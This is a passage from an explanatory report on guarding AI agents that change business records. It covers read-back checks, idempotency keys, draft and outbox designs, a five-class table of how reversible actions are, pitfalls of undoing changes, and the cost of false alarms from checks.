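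These gains may be larger than a company would get, because the researchers told the comparison agents to retry without checking. Each figure also comes from only 25 runs in a simulator. In a separate test, an agent that checked but never retried did about as well as one that did both.

The check has to compare every important field, because an invoice can have the right number but lack an amount. Some systems also take a while to show a change, so a harness that reads too soon may report an existing order as missing. Mansoor and colleagues therefore allowed the harness to return "unknown", then wait and check again.

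The harness also gave each request an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving system recognise and ignore a repeat. It calculated the key from the agent, the action, the action's details and the approximate time. This catches an identical request sent moments later. It would miss a duplicate order that the agent had rewritten slightly, and it could discard a genuine second order for the same part.

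Reading back one record doesn't reveal accidental changes to others. The checks that Rana and Ivanov ran after each ERP-Bench task also tested whether the agent had left unrelated records alone. A company could similarly compare the records that changed with those that the request should have affected.

### Drafts and undo

Keeping an agent's changes in a draft lets the software run other checks before the changes take effect. In *Cordon* (2026), an agent changes a separate copy of the data, and the software holds outgoing messages and orders in an outbox. It releases these only after checking all the changes together. Such a check could add up the two orders for 200 seals, which would each pass a $5,000 limit if checked separately.

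*Beyond Task Success* (2026) outlines a similar design for purchasing, in which the agent drafts an order and the software checks the supplier, the budget and the spending threshold before issuing it. The paper presents this as a worked scenario and does not measure its effect.

The company may still be able to undo a wrong change after it goes through. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes. The examples from a plant are illustrations.

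| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Searching for work orders |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved value | Changing a job's priority |
| Compensable | A further action with a known cost and an acceptable result | Creating a work order, then cancelling it, which leaves a cancelled record |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Stopping a machine |
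| Irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Sending confidential prices to a competitor |

People can disagree about which class a tool belongs in. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools with help from an AI system, the ratings matched the draft list for only 75, and most of the other ratings were stricter. If a plant orders seals, it may be able to cancel the order for a fee, which suggests "compensable", but Waghmare and Sufi treat anything deliberately sent to an outsider as irreversible.

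Undoing a change can destroy someone else's work. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and then a person changed it. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the person's change every time. Restoring the copy only when nobody had changed the file after the agent protected the person's change but left the agent's mistake in place. Merging the versions solved both problems when the two edits were in different paragraphs, but not when they were on the same line.

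Undoing an agent's change to a parts record can also erase a later correction. Suppose an agent raises the minimum stock of seals from 20 to 130, and a storekeeper then corrects the supplier's address. Restoring the whole record would bring back the wrong address. The harness should restore only the minimum stock, and only if it is still 130. If someone has since changed it to 50, a person has to decide what it should be.

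Some systems prepare in advance to undo their actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which plans a compensating action for each step and runs these in reverse order if the job fails, and STRATUS, whose undo agent keeps a list of everything done. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

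An automatic undo also needs a trigger. The job to order seals finished without an error, so nothing would trigger the compensating action or the undo list until somebody questioned the figure of 400.

### Keeping the checks accurate

Even a good check can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, ten of them wrong. A check that blocks nine of the ten errors and 2% of the 490 correct actions will block about ten correct actions a day, more than half of all the actions it blocks. Staff who repeatedly have to release correct actions may start releasing blocked actions without looking. This is why *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring false denials as well as the problems a control prevents.

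Often one person understands a rule and another can program it. A buyer knows when an order for 400 seals makes sense, while the integrator knows how the purchasing system stores the quantity. For instance, both have to review the rule when a supplier changes its pack size, because an order for "4" may then mean four boxes of 100.

A company also has to decide what happens when a check breaks. In the airline tests, Reddy and colleagues let the action go ahead so that a programming error couldn't stop the agent from working. That is reasonable for changing a job's priority but risky for a purchase or for closing a safety inspection, which the harness should hold until the check works again. Some broken checks give no error, like the 67 in Wu's system that ran empty code and always passed. A company can find these by using a test copy of the system to regularly send each check one request it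 should block and one it should allow.
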